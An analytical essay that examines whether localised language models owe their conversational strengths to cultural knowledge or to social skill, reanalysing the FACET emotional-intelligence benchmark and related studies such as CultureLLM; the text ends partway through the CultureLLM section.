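# Social skill and stored knowledge in culturally localised language models

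## The claim and the distinctions it rests on

A localised language model is one that developers have adapted to, or built mainly for, a single culture or language community. Developers make such models because general-purpose systems learn mostly from English text and tend to pick up English speakers' habits from it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of politeness, which differs between cultures, although systems trained mainly on English tend towards direct, Anglophone manners. A localised model may avoid this, but it is less clear whether it does so because it holds more information about the culture or because it behaves differently with the same information.

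At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger that there is nothing to pay. Under *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean, the passenger should recognise the courtesy and insist on paying. A model might explain this rule correctly when asked but, when playing the passenger, thank the driver and get out. The model's knowledge–behaviour gap is the share of cases in which it can state the norm correctly but does not act on it. The taxi example comes from *We Politely Insist* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios built around Persian social life.

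In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce FACET, a test of emotional intelligence in Chinese and English. In the discussion section, they make the general claim that localised models do well in emotional conversation because they have absorbed how people in the culture interact, not because they have better facts. They attribute the advantage to "the enactment of emotional scripts" and hold that facts about emotion alone would not produce it. For support they cite CultureLLM, a set of models fine-tuned for particular cultures, which they did not test with FACET.

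The claim uses terms from philosophy, psychology and linguistics (declarative and procedural knowledge, pragmatic competence, scripts), and some of them are disputed in those fields.

### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction between knowing *that* and knowing *how* its modern form in the 1940s, most fully in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). For example, a person knows *that* Turin is in Italy and knows *how* to play the piano. Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that knowing how comes down to knowing facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, he denied that a poor player of a game could become a good one just by being told some set of truths. He also pointed to the way people learn: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated."

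Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. Suppose doing anything intelligently requires first considering a proposition about how to do it. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, so it too would need a prior act of consideration, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle borrowed another version from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and adding more statements of this kind will not help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to carry out an operation. The taxi case has the same structure. One can tell the model that taarof applies to fares, and then that the driver's last remark was a taarof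 offer, but at some point the model has to produce the fitting reply.

Psychologists developed the distinction into a theory of learning. According to Anderson (1985), people in an unfamiliar domain start by applying general, "weak" problem-solving procedures to the facts they have about it. From these first solutions they compile production rules, which specify what to do given a particular goal and situation. Learners are slow and make many errors while they still have to recall and interpret the facts, and become fast once they can apply the rules instead. A visitor to Tehran who has read a guidebook remembers the paragraph on taarof, wonders whether it covers taxis and works out something to say, while a resident simply insists on paying. On this account, people develop skill from facts. A localised model that behaves better might likewise do so because its training supplied facts that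 further training turned into habits, in which case both facts and skill would explain the improvement.

The evidence that skill and stored knowledge are separable in people comes largely from amnesia. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) examined H.M., who had been unable to form new memories of facts or events since a 1953 operation on both sides of the hippocampal region of his brain. His intelligence remained above average, and he could still acquire new motor skills. For example, he improved over ten trials at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror.

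Many psychologists and philosophers took this to show two separate memory systems, but the inference is weaker than it looks. H.M. needed verbal instructions at the start of every trial and could not intentionally perform the task without them. Critics take this to suggest that facts played a part in the skill all along. Emma Gregory, Michael McCloskey and colleagues studied a later patient, L.S.J., whose case is reported in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*. They found that she had lost much of her factual knowledge, including which artists made famous works, but had kept facts bound up with the practice of art, music, flying and driving. General factual memory and practised skill can therefore separate, though some facts seem to survive along with the skill they serve. Tracing a star in a mirror is also very different from declining a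 favour gracefully, and neither patient's case bears directly on social conduct.

### The intellectualist reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the philosophical question in *Knowing How* (2001), which argues from grammar that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should be true if Mary knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way in which she herself could swim.

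Intellectualism faces an obvious difficulty. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truly tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes it but still cannot swim. Intellectualists answer that the pupil knows the right fact under the wrong "mode of presentation", because he grasps the way of swimming by looking at it and would have to grasp it practically. Critics suspect that grasping it practically just means having the ability. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to defend the idea by comparison with computer programs, which break a task down into operations that the system can already execute. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the Stanley and Williamson proposal as highly contested and lists later alternatives on both sides.

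The outcome of this dispute does not matter much for testing language models, because both sides accept the poolside case. A follower of Ryle thinks the pupil lacks an ability, and an intellectualist thinks he lacks a practical grasp of a fact, but both expect him to answer the question correctly and fail the swimming test. People can also perform well while misdescribing what they do. Ball players who reliably make catches believe they watch the ball all the way, but their eyes jump ahead of it. The distinction between these two kinds of performance therefore holds whichever side is right. Declarative knowledge here means knowledge that a person or model can state, such as "in Iran one first declines an offer of tea". Procedural competence is the ability to do what fits the situation, whether or not one can state the rule.

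Even so, the analogy with people is weak in one respect. Talking about swimming is a different activity from swimming, but a language model both explains and performs taarof by producing text. Its explanation is also a performance, and presumably a well-practised one, since such models learn from so much encyclopaedic prose. A difference between the two scores is therefore not enough to show that the network has two stores of knowledge.

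### Judging what is appropriate

"Pragmatic" in the FACET claim refers to pragmatics, the study of language in use. In 1983 the linguists Geoffrey Leech and Jenny Thomas divided the field into pragmalinguistics and sociopragmatics, and *Directions in Sociopragmatics* (Haugh, Kádár and Terkourafi, 2021) starts from that division. Pragmalinguistics concerns the forms and strategies that a language offers and the meanings they convey. Sociopragmatics concerns how speakers perceive the situation, including its norms, and hence what they find appropriate in it. A speaker with pragmalinguistic competence has the forms, but needs sociopragmatic competence to judge what to say, to whom and how directly, given roles, status and local expectations.

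In Japanese business email, attaching the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama* to a surname is a matter of form, while deciding how much to soften a refusal, given the relative rank of writer and reader, is a matter of judgement. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, describe an exchange in which someone asks whether a report will be ready by five o'clock and a Japanese colleague answers "It is possible", meaning to signal doubt. A literal translation misleads an American reader, who takes the reply as agreement. Tenzer and colleagues also imagine a model that endorses strong hierarchy in a values questionnaire but phrases a workplace email bluntly, and they conclude that agreement with a culture's values is different from pragmatic competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly concludes that current systems reproduce the surface markers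 of politeness but do not apply the norms robustly across cultures.

The division is only a partial guide to cultural competence. Haugh and his co-editors consider the original account under-developed on the role of culture in producing and interpreting meaning. They also separate two senses of "norm": what people in a group most often do, and what they think one should do. These can diverge, and a model might learn the first from ordinary conversations and the second from etiquette guides. Lv and colleagues speak of models mastering "socio-pragmatic heuristics", which are rules of thumb for choosing wording or a response, such as softening a refusal to a superior. A model could learn such a heuristic from either kind of material.

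### Scripts, and why test format settles little

A script is a learned sequence of expected moves in a familiar situation. The idea comes from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977). Their standard example is the restaurant, where customers enter, order, eat and pay. A reader who knows this script and learns only that a man ordered and later paid assumes that he ate. Taarof has scripts too, such as an offer followed by a refusal, a renewed offer and an acceptance.

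Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard use "cultural script" to mean a statement of an attitude or norm about ways of speaking that people in a culture widely take for granted, for example that it is bad to tell another person outright what they must do. They phrase these statements in a small vocabulary of simple words that they believe have equivalents in every language. The word "enactment" in the FACET claim fits Schank and Abelson's sense of "script" better, because their scripts describe a sequence of moves.

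Either kind can be written down as facts. Schank and Abelson were partly designing programs to understand stories, and their colleagues wrote scripts out as explicit data for those programs. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a recent project on aligning models with cultural norms, does something similar with conventions. Under its instructions, a model reads a description of someone's behaviour and states the standing norm that the behaviour follows or breaks. The model must "describe the knowledge, without judging the person or deciding what they should do". The same convention can also reach a model as a conversation. *NormGenesis* (2025) generates specific norms for each language and category, then dialogues in which every turn is labelled with the norm and the other speaker's reaction.

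The format of a test therefore does not settle which kind of knowledge it measures. *Cultural Compass* (2026) observes that existing work on cultural norms mostly uses true-false statements or multiple-choice questions, and supports open-ended testing instead. Open-ended tests are closer to real use, but multiple-choice items can also test social skill. One of FACET's tasks describes a social dilemma and has the model choose the best reply, which takes much of the judgement that a conversation would. Conversely, a model can get through a role-play by recalling a written rule and reasoning from it step by step. The information in the prompt matters more than the format. If the prompt names the culture and spells out the norm, the model only has to apply it, but if the prompt gives neither, the model must also notice that a norm is relevant and recall it.

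### Ways of localising a model

The lightest form of localisation is prompting, which puts cultural information into the input and leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Tenzer and colleagues compared three prompts for translating five American workplace emails into Japanese with GPT-4.5. The first only asked for a translation, the second named a Japanese colleague as the recipient, and the third added explicit guidance on Japanese business communication. They found that culturally tailored prompts can improve the fit of the translation. Naming the recipient adds a cue but no facts about etiquette, so comparing the prompts can help separate the effect of a cue from the effect of added facts. Because its weights stay the same, a prompted model does not count as a localised model in the sense used here, but it is useful to compare with one.

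Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples. These may be answers to opinion surveys, as in CultureLLM, or scenarios and dialogues like those *NormGenesis* generates. Survey answers mostly express values and beliefs, while dialogues show how people behave, so a model may not learn the same thing from both.

Further pre-training continues the model's original task, predicting the next piece of text, on a large body of local writing. News, forums and fiction from one country contain both facts about its customs and examples of people following them, so it is hard to attribute an improvement after such training to one or the other.

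Finally, a regional laboratory may develop a model mainly for its home market and choose the training text, human raters and conversational style to suit local users. The models that Lv and colleagues treat as localised are of this type. They come from Chinese companies and laboratories, and the FACET team expected them to have had more exposure to Chinese data and to Chinese practices in conversational training.

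These routes differ in how well they allow a fair comparison. The proper comparison for a localised model is its base model, the model that developers adapted to make it. (Elsewhere "base" often means a model without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.) Fine-tuning and further pre-training start from an existing model, so an experimenter can run both the base and localised models on the same test. A regional laboratory's model usually has no unlocalised counterpart. It differs from a foreign competitor in size, data, tuning and house style all at once, and any of these differences might explain why it converses better.

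### Four explanations

When a localised model does better than another model in conversation, at least four explanations are possible, and more than one may apply to the same model.

- On the knowledge explanation, the localised model has more facts about the culture, or more accurate ones.
- On the skill explanation, which is the one Lv and colleagues favour, the localised model applies what it knows more reliably in interaction.
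- On the default explanation, both models have the facts and the skill, but the localised one assumes the local culture without anyone telling it to.
- On the style explanation, the advantage comes from general conversational style, better instruction following or the taste of whoever judges the replies, and has nothing to do with culture.

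## The FACET study and what its numbers support

Lv and colleagues studied whether emotional intelligence in a language model is one ability or several, and they make their claim about localised models in one paragraph of the paper. They tested nine models from 2025, four from US companies (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-4) and five from Chinese companies or laboratories (Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6).

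### How the test works

FACET has 480 items, each in a Chinese and an English version. Of these, 300 have a fixed answer, and they divide equally among five tasks:

- **Apparent emotion recognition.** The narrator of a short story expresses a feeling openly. A newcomer to a big city describes colleagues who stop talking when he walks in, and the answer is loneliness.
- **Hidden emotion recognition.** The feeling differs from the literal words. A wife who has caught her husband deleting messages to an ex-girlfriend remarks that the two of them are chatting happily and offers to leave them to it. The answer is dissatisfaction or anger.
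- **Emotion prediction.** The model infers a feeling from the situation alone. An 18-year-old walks in as her brother's classmates laugh at a video of her, aged ten, playing a princess in a bedsheet.
- **Social adequacy.** The model chooses the best of several replies to a dilemma, such as what a best man should tell a suspicious bride the day before the wedding.
- **Crisis recognition.** The model grades a person's suicide risk on a five-level scale.

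In the three emotion tasks, the model picks from a list of 62 labels, and only an exact match counts. Some labels are close in meaning, such as "irritability" and "annoyance", so a model can understand a story fairly well and still score nothing.

The other 180 items test conversation. Two models reply to a message from a distressed user, and a judge compares the replies on one of five qualities: matching the user's mood, showing empathetic understanding, helping the user explore the feeling ("emotion deepening"), helping the user cope ("emotion regulation"), and sounding natural. Most of these items have only one message and one reply, which Lv and colleagues list among the study's limitations. This matters for their claim about emotional scripts because one reply contains at most one or two of a script's moves.

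The judge is Gemini-2.5-Pro, which is also one of the nine contestants. It sees the two replies without the models' names, in both orders, and decides which is better and by how much. A rating system then turns these verdicts into a league table. Lv and colleagues call the ratings Elo, after the system that chess federations use. In standard Elo, if player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score is

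1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings imply an even match, and a lead of 100 points implies winning about 64% of the time. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. The appendix describes a variant called TrueSkill, which represents each model's ability as a bell curve with a mean and an uncertainty. FACET's version also gives larger wins more weight, so its points translate only loosely into chances of winning.

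To compare the two halves of the test, Lv and colleagues convert both to standard scores, or Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the average of the nine. They then subtract:

ΔZ = Z(subjective) − Z(objective).

"Subjective" refers to the conversation ratings and "objective" to accuracy on the fixed-answer tasks. In Chinese, the nine conversation ratings average 1,044 with a standard deviation of 122, so GPT-5's rating of 825 has a Z of −1.80. Its accuracy of 63.0%, against an average of 55.3% and a standard deviation of 5.8 points, has a Z of +1.32. The subjective Z minus the objective Z is about −3.11, the lowest difference in the study.

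### What the models scored

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese (%) | Accuracy, English (%) | Conversation rating, Chinese | Conversation rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 53.8 | 825 | 949 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 64.3 | 57.4 | 1,088 | 1,041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 994 | 1,079 |
| Grok-4 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 975 | 1,089 |
| Kimi-K2 | 51.8 | 46.9 | 1,214 | 1,263 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1 | 39.8 | 996 | 891 |
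| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 44.0 | 1,054 | 1,164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7 | 43.7 | 997 | 1,150 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.2 | 49.7 | 1,252 | 1,080 |

GPT-5 ranks second in accuracy in both languages, but in conversation it ranks last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-K2 has below-average accuracy, yet it ranks first in English conversation and second in Chinese, with a ΔZ of about +2 in each. Doubao ranks first in Chinese conversation but fifth in English, and its ΔZ falls from +1.90 in Chinese to −0.22 in English.

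One item illustrates how the replies differ. A woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he remembered a colleague's wife's birthday the week before. Doubao's reply points out that contrast and includes a question about how it felt to force a smile through dinner. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledges her feelings, then presents communication frameworks and a list of options.

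Lv and colleagues use ΔZ to sort the models into "cognitive-dominant", "interactive-dominant" and "context-dependent" types. ΔZ measures a model's balance between the two halves, so a model can be called dominant in one half and still be poor at both. For example, they call GLM-4.5 interactive-dominant, although its Chinese conversation rating is below average. Its ΔZ in Chinese is positive because its accuracy is the lowest of the nine models.

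### The argument at its strongest

Lv and colleagues attribute the localised models' performance to "culturally specific procedural and pragmatic competence". Their best evidence is Doubao, whose advantage appears in Chinese and in conversation, where a learned feel for Chinese interaction should show. The largest difference is in empathetic understanding, where Doubao's rating is 1,391 in Chinese and 989 in English. Its accuracy in Chinese does not stand out, as it should if Doubao did well there because it had better information about emotions. If it were simply a better conversationalist, it should do about as well in English.

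Lv and colleagues interpret GPT-5 as showing the opposite pattern. It recognises emotions in Chinese text better than most of the other models, but its Chinese replies do poorly. They suggest that it contains knowledge about Chinese emotional life but still follows English conversational habits.

The FACET study also examines which tasks account for the differences between languages. Across the nine models, the Chinese–English gap in overall conversation scores correlates at 0.91 with the gap in empathetic understanding and at 0.86 with the gap in naturalness. Among the fixed-answer tasks, the gap in social adequacy has almost no correlation with the overall gap (−0.10). The study interprets these results to mean that models share general social norms across languages but differ in how they put culture-specific emotion into practice. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because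 each task is part of the total it is compared with and there are only nine models.

### What the accuracy scores measure

The fixed-answer tasks mostly test whether a model can read emotion, judge a dilemma and grade risk, but the argument assumes that they measure declarative knowledge of a culture. No item tests whether a model knows what a guest in Chengdu should bring to dinner, or what white flowers mean at a funeral. Lv and colleagues attribute the even results in social adequacy to the items' reliance on globally recognised norms. They also translated the items and used back-translation to check that the two versions matched in meaning and intensity. This makes the languages comparable, but it leaves little room for an answer that is right in China and wrong in the United States. A model could therefore know far more about Chinese customs than other models do and score no higher on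 FACET.

Social adequacy is also the fixed-answer task closest to socio-pragmatic competence. In Chinese, the Chinese-developed models average 64.7% on it and the US models 63.1%. In English, the averages are 64.3% and 63.9%. The Chinese-developed models' lead is 1.2 points larger in Chinese than in English, a difference of less than one item in 60. If localised models had mastered Chinese rules of thumb for choosing a response, some of that skill might have appeared here, but this is a weak test because the norms are general.

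A benchmark called CEDAR comes closer to testing cultural knowledge of emotion. Dai, Shen and colleagues (*Tears or Cheers?*, 2026) built it only from scenarios that seemed likely to evoke different feelings in different cultures, and had at least five native speakers of each language label every scenario. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asian viewers but may look festive to others. On the text-only items, Kimi-K2 scored 40.8% in Chinese and 56.7% in English, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 43.2% and 55.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.5% and 61.8%, Gemini-2.5-Flash 43.1% and 57.5%, and GPT-4o 40.3% and 53.7%. The average drop from English to Chinese is about 14 points for both the two Chinese-developed models and the three US ones.

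These results support the premise that Chinese-developed models have no special store of knowledge about Chinese emotion more strongly than FACET's own scores do. But they also complicate it, because Dai and colleagues present CEDAR as an alternative to tests of declarative knowledge; its questions are about how people in a culture interpret a scene. If the skill that localised models are supposed to have absorbed includes sensitivity to local interpretation, Kimi-K2 and Qwen show no sign of that sensitivity here.

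### No model before and after localisation

No two models in FACET differ only in localisation, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that grouping models by country is a practical way of sampling, not a full account of how developers trained them. CultureLLM's fine-tuned models have a known base model, but they were not among the nine models FACET tested.

Comparing a localised model with its base can also show that the localised model does worse. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports that Sarvam-M, an Indian model, scored 35% on questions about Indian social norms, while its base model scored 61%. The test covered norms, not emotional conversation, but it shows that a model's local origin is poor evidence of how localisation changed it.

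Kimi-K2's conversation rating is higher in English than in Chinese, and its ΔZ is the same in both. Its replies are at least as appealing when they address English speakers' problems as when they address Chinese speakers', so mastery of Chinese scripts is unlikely to explain their appeal. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 also have higher conversation ratings in English.

### Is there a home advantage?

If Chinese-developed models owe their success to knowing how Chinese people interact, their lead over US models should be larger in Chinese than in English. The following calculation, which does not appear in the FACET paper, tests this using the published averages.

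| | Chinese | English | Chinese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean conversation rating, five Chinese-developed models | 1,102.5 | 1,109.5 | −7.1 |
| Mean conversation rating, four US models | 970.7 | 1,039.4 | −68.8 |
| Lead of the Chinese-developed models | 131.8 | 70.1 | **+61.7** |

Subtracting one lead from the other cancels out general conversational ability, which helps a model in both languages. It also cancels out any overall difference between the Chinese and English rating scales, which come from separate contests.

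The result, about +62 points, is positive, as Lv and colleagues would predict. On the standard Elo scale, it would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 59%. But the models within each group differ greatly, so the standard error, which estimates how much the result would typically vary with a different selection of similar models, is about 74 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly −115 to +240, so the data are compatible with a large home advantage, no advantage, or a moderate disadvantage.

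The whole effect comes from two models. Doubao's rating is 172 points higher in Chinese than in English, and Qwen's is 104 points higher, while the other three Chinese-developed models have lower ratings in Chinese. The contrast falls to +17 without Doubao, to +34 without Qwen, and to −35 without both. Qwen is also a doubtful example of cultural skill. Its Chinese rating is below average, and is higher than its English rating because Qwen comes last in English.

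The same calculation for accuracy gives −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. Chinese-developed models trail the US models by 9.5 points in Chinese and 8.1 in English, so they show no home advantage on the fixed-answer tasks. This agrees with Lv and colleagues, who base their inference on the localised models' unremarkable accuracy. However, it lends their argument little support, because the tasks hardly test facts about China.

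The ratings for individual tasks also weaken their reading of GPT-5. Its conversation rating is 124 points higher in English than in Chinese, but most of that difference comes from emotion regulation, where the judge looks for useful ways of coping. GPT-5's rating on that task is 870 in Chinese and 1,474 in English. Its ratings for matching the user's mood, empathetic understanding and naturalness are higher in Chinese. Lv and colleagues consider the last two the qualities most dependent on culture.

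The head-to-head results show the same pattern as the ratings, with GPT-5 doing better in Chinese than in English against each of three Chinese-developed models. Excluding draws, it won 11.5% of Chinese comparisons and 1.4% of English ones against Kimi-K2, 33.8% and 24.9% against DeepSeek-R1, and 34.7% and 8.7% against Doubao. Ratings can differ from head-to-head results because they also depend on other opponents and on margins of victory. Still, if English conversational habits hampered GPT-5, it should have done worse against these models in Chinese.

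Doubao shows no special advantage in Chinese on another test. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had models support a simulated user through long conversations and tracked the user's mood as bad news arrived. For instance, a user who regrets past choices might be compared with more successful peers at a family gathering. Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 47.2 overall in English and 42.4 in Chinese, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 42.7 and 37.4. Doubao therefore led Gemini by about 5 points in both languages, whereas on FACET it leads by 39 rating points in English and 164 in Chinese.

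Tan and colleagues scored the user's mood, whereas FACET scores the reply. Tan and colleagues also guided the models' replies with established strategies for regulating emotion, which may have evened out differences in manner. Their result suggests that Doubao is good at emotional support in both languages. FACET's larger Chinese advantage may then reflect qualities of wording that the mood scores do not measure, and those could be cultural or merely stylistic.

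### Style, and a judge that also competes

Lv and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence for a stylistic explanation. They counted bullet points, stock openings such as "I understand how you feel" and stock closings such as "I'm here to listen", and measured the length of replies. Models that relied on stock phrases received lower ratings for empathetic understanding and naturalness, and heavier formatting was associated with less apparent warmth. They conclude that users find such replies inauthentic, and that training a model to give structured help may make it seem colder.

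However, Gemini gave the verdicts behind these ratings, and its prompts counted the same features against a reply. The prompt for empathetic understanding lists "I understand how you feel" among the universal phrases that a good reply avoids. The prompt for naturalness discourages "First, second", more than three suggestions, more than two questions and sentences of over 35 words. Gemini also had to apply a length penalty. English replies of up to 300 words had no penalty, those of 300 to 480 words had their winning margin reduced by one level, and longer ones had to be clearly superior to win. The corresponding thresholds in Chinese were 500 and 800 characters.

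These are reasonable rules for comforting someone in a chat window, but they were bound to lower the score of a model that answers heartbreak with a numbered plan, whatever the culture. None of the five prompts mentions culture or what would be fitting in China, and some of the criteria, such as preferring open questions to closed ones, come from counselling practice. A high rating in Chinese therefore shows that the judge found a reply brief, specific and informal. It shows that the reply was culturally apt only to the extent that replies with those qualities are.

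Style alone explains Doubao's lead in Chinese less well, because a generally pleasant manner should help in English too. But a model may format its replies differently in different languages, and Lv and colleagues did not adjust the ratings for bullet points or stock phrases. The lead might remain after such an adjustment or shrink a good deal.

Gemini is both the judge and one of the models tested, which adds a further uncertainty. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing seven judges with three psychological experts on 75 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. GPT-5 agreed with the experts slightly more overall (0.665 against Gemini's 0.641), but Gemini was more consistent across tasks and agreed with them much more on naturalness (0.570 against 0.429). Lv and colleagues do not give separate figures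 for Chinese and English, so it is unclear whether Gemini judges Chinese replies as well as English ones.

Hiding the models' names prevents Gemini from favouring a reply because of its label, but not from favouring writing that resembles its own. There is no obvious self-preference in the English ratings, where Gemini comes seventh. In Chinese it comes third, and it is the only US model with a higher conversation rating in Chinese than in English. Gemini may converse unusually well in Chinese, or it may favour its own Chinese style. Leaving it out of the US group raises the home-advantage contrast from +62 to +100, with a standard error of 64, which is more favourable to the localised models but still inconclusive. Gemini's preference for certain styles could still affect the remaining comparisons.

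### Does naming the country help?

FACET cannot test the default explanation, because its models received each item in one language with no instruction about which culture to assume. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It collected 400 everyday events and asked how a person would feel about each, for instance after leaving a restaurant without tipping. At least five native annotators in each of six countries (the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico) chose among joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and no particular emotion. Models then answered with and without the sentence "You live in [country]".

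Belay and colleagues report that naming the country in local-language prompts improved accuracy, with examples ranging from 1 point for GPT-4 in Spanish to 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi. Their tables do not support the larger gains. On the emotion task in Hindi, GPT-4's accuracy is 40% with the country named and 41% without. The reported 21 points equals the difference between that 41% and GPT-4's 62% on an easier task, which only required choosing between positive, negative and neutral. The reported 9-point gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amharic also matches a difference between scores on the two tasks. On the emotion task alone, its accuracy falls from 53% to 49% when the prompt names the country.

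Across the ten models and five non-English languages that appear in both tables, naming the country raises accuracy by an average of 1 point, with individual changes ranging from −6 to +9. The four proprietary models gain slightly more when the prompt is in English, about 3 points on average for the same five countries. This would make sense if a prompt in Hindi or German already suggests a country more clearly than an English one does. These results modestly support the default explanation, but failure to guess the intended country seems to account for only a small part of a model's errors on this test.

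A model's accuracy on CuLEmo may also rise or fall because it becomes more or less inclined to attribute feelings to people, without any change in how well it understands their customs. German annotators chose "no particular emotion" for 87% of the events, so a program that always gave that answer would beat every model in the study on German, where the best score was 72%. In Arabic, the same program would score 58%, against a best score of 59%.

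Instructions in the local language are not a reliable cue either. Dai and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B matched Japanese annotators on 30.5% of CEDAR's picture-based items with Japanese instructions and 44.1% with English ones.

### The same model before and after training

Some recent studies do compare a model with its own earlier version on emotional tasks. In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which emotion a work of art would evoke in English, Chinese or Arabic speakers, and why. For example, a solitary figure looking at the moon may suggest loneliness to Chinese speakers and contentment to English and Arabic speakers. They tested each open model in its original form, then with cultural notes added to the prompt, and after fine-tuning on labels and explanations from native speakers. The notes linked things in the picture, such as a full moon or a crane, to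 the feelings they tend to evoke in the relevant culture.

For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy on Chinese viewers' emotions rose from 38.7% to 63.9% with the notes and to 76.9% with fine-tuning. For Arabic speakers the figures were 38.0%, 44.2% and 61.6%, and for English speakers 57.6%, 58.8% and 67.2%. The notes produced a large gain for Chinese without changing the model's weights, which favours the knowledge explanation. But part of that gain did not come from knowledge of China, because randomly chosen notes raised Chinese accuracy to 55.1% and notes about the wrong culture raised it to 53.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that any such notes push the model towards the emotions common in the test. Accuracy was about 10 points higher with the right notes than with notes about the wrong culture.

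However, fine-tuning made the models' explanations worse. Another language model scored the explanations on a five-point scale, and Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 3.42 to 2.50. Native Chinese speakers preferred the original model's explanation in 76% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 13%. Across the open models, explanations shrank from about 30 words to 15 and became generic.

Training on cultural material improved these models' choice of labels but harmed their free-form writing. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that each picture came with several different human explanations, and training on all of them rewarded short, bland sentences compatible with any. The models may instead have acquired a skill they could no longer put into words, though Chen and colleagues' explanation is simpler. Either way, the result runs against the general form of the FACET claim, since Lv and colleagues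 expect localised models to be unremarkable at labels and good at open-ended replies. The comparison with Doubao is loose, because the models were explaining pictures rather than comforting anyone, and a single fine-tuned model served all three cultures.

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) tests conversation directly, in Japanese. Crowd workers in Japan wrote 4,125 short dialogues between patients with chronic illnesses and supporters, covering 280 situations and 28 emotions. Reviewers edited or flagged dialogues in which the sympathy might do harm, such as a supporter agreeing that a patient should punch the doctor. She and colleagues then fine-tuned LLM-jp-3.1-13b, a Japanese model, and compared its replies before and after. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge, having excluded any model that had generated dialogues for the comparison. They report notable improvements in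 fluency, general empathy and empathy with the specific emotion.

The skill explanation predicts this kind of gain from training on dialogue, but so do other explanations. The original model was already Japanese, so the training may have taught it how to talk to patients more than how to talk to Japanese people. The 100 test situations came from the same collection as the training dialogues. She and colleagues also gave the lowest mark to any reply that did not follow the required two-turn format, so a model could have raised its score just by learning the format.

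## What fine-tuning on survey answers changes

CultureLLM, which Lv and colleagues cite in support of their claim, is a set of models trained on opinion surveys. The training data contain no conversations, so any advantage these models have over their base model probably doesn't come from practice with a culture's scripts. The work dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Later researchers have applied the method to open models, and their tests show more about what the training changes.

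### From fifty questions to nine models

The World Values Survey is an international research project that has asked people about family, religion, politics and morals since 1981. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, took 50 of the 294 questions in its 2017–2022 round. These ask, for example, whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, whether immigration increases crime, and how often robberies occur in the neighbourhood. Li and colleagues justify the choice with a theory from social psychology, attitude–behaviour consistency, which holds that people's opinions are closely related to what they do. They built the models in five steps:

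1. They rewrote each question as a multiple-choice prompt, with options such as 1 for "strongly agree" and 4 for "strongly disagree".
2. GPT-4 rephrased each question several times. A smaller language model, BERT, turned the original and each new version into lists of numbers that reflect meaning, and Li and colleagues discarded any version whose similarity to the original was 0.8 or less (identical texts score 1). They aimed for five versions per question.
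3. A program turned each version into a template by marking words that could change. GPT-4 suggested synonyms that fitted the context, the program inserted some of them at random, and the similarity filter ran again. Two sentences from each template gave 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new questions.
4. Li and colleagues paired every version of a question with the average answer from one culture. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the answer is "disagree" for the United States and "strongly agree" for Arabic culture, which Jordan and Iraq represent.
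5. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each culture's pairs separately, at a cost of about six dollars per model.

Fine-tuning on survey answers produced nine models, one each for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish culture. Another model, CultureLLM-One, was trained on all nine sets together. All the training text is in English. The filter for paraphrases was not strict, since it accepted one that replaced making one's parents proud with bringing them "vanity". Still, 50 people rated a sample of the paraphrases 4.6 out of 5 on average for similarity in meaning.

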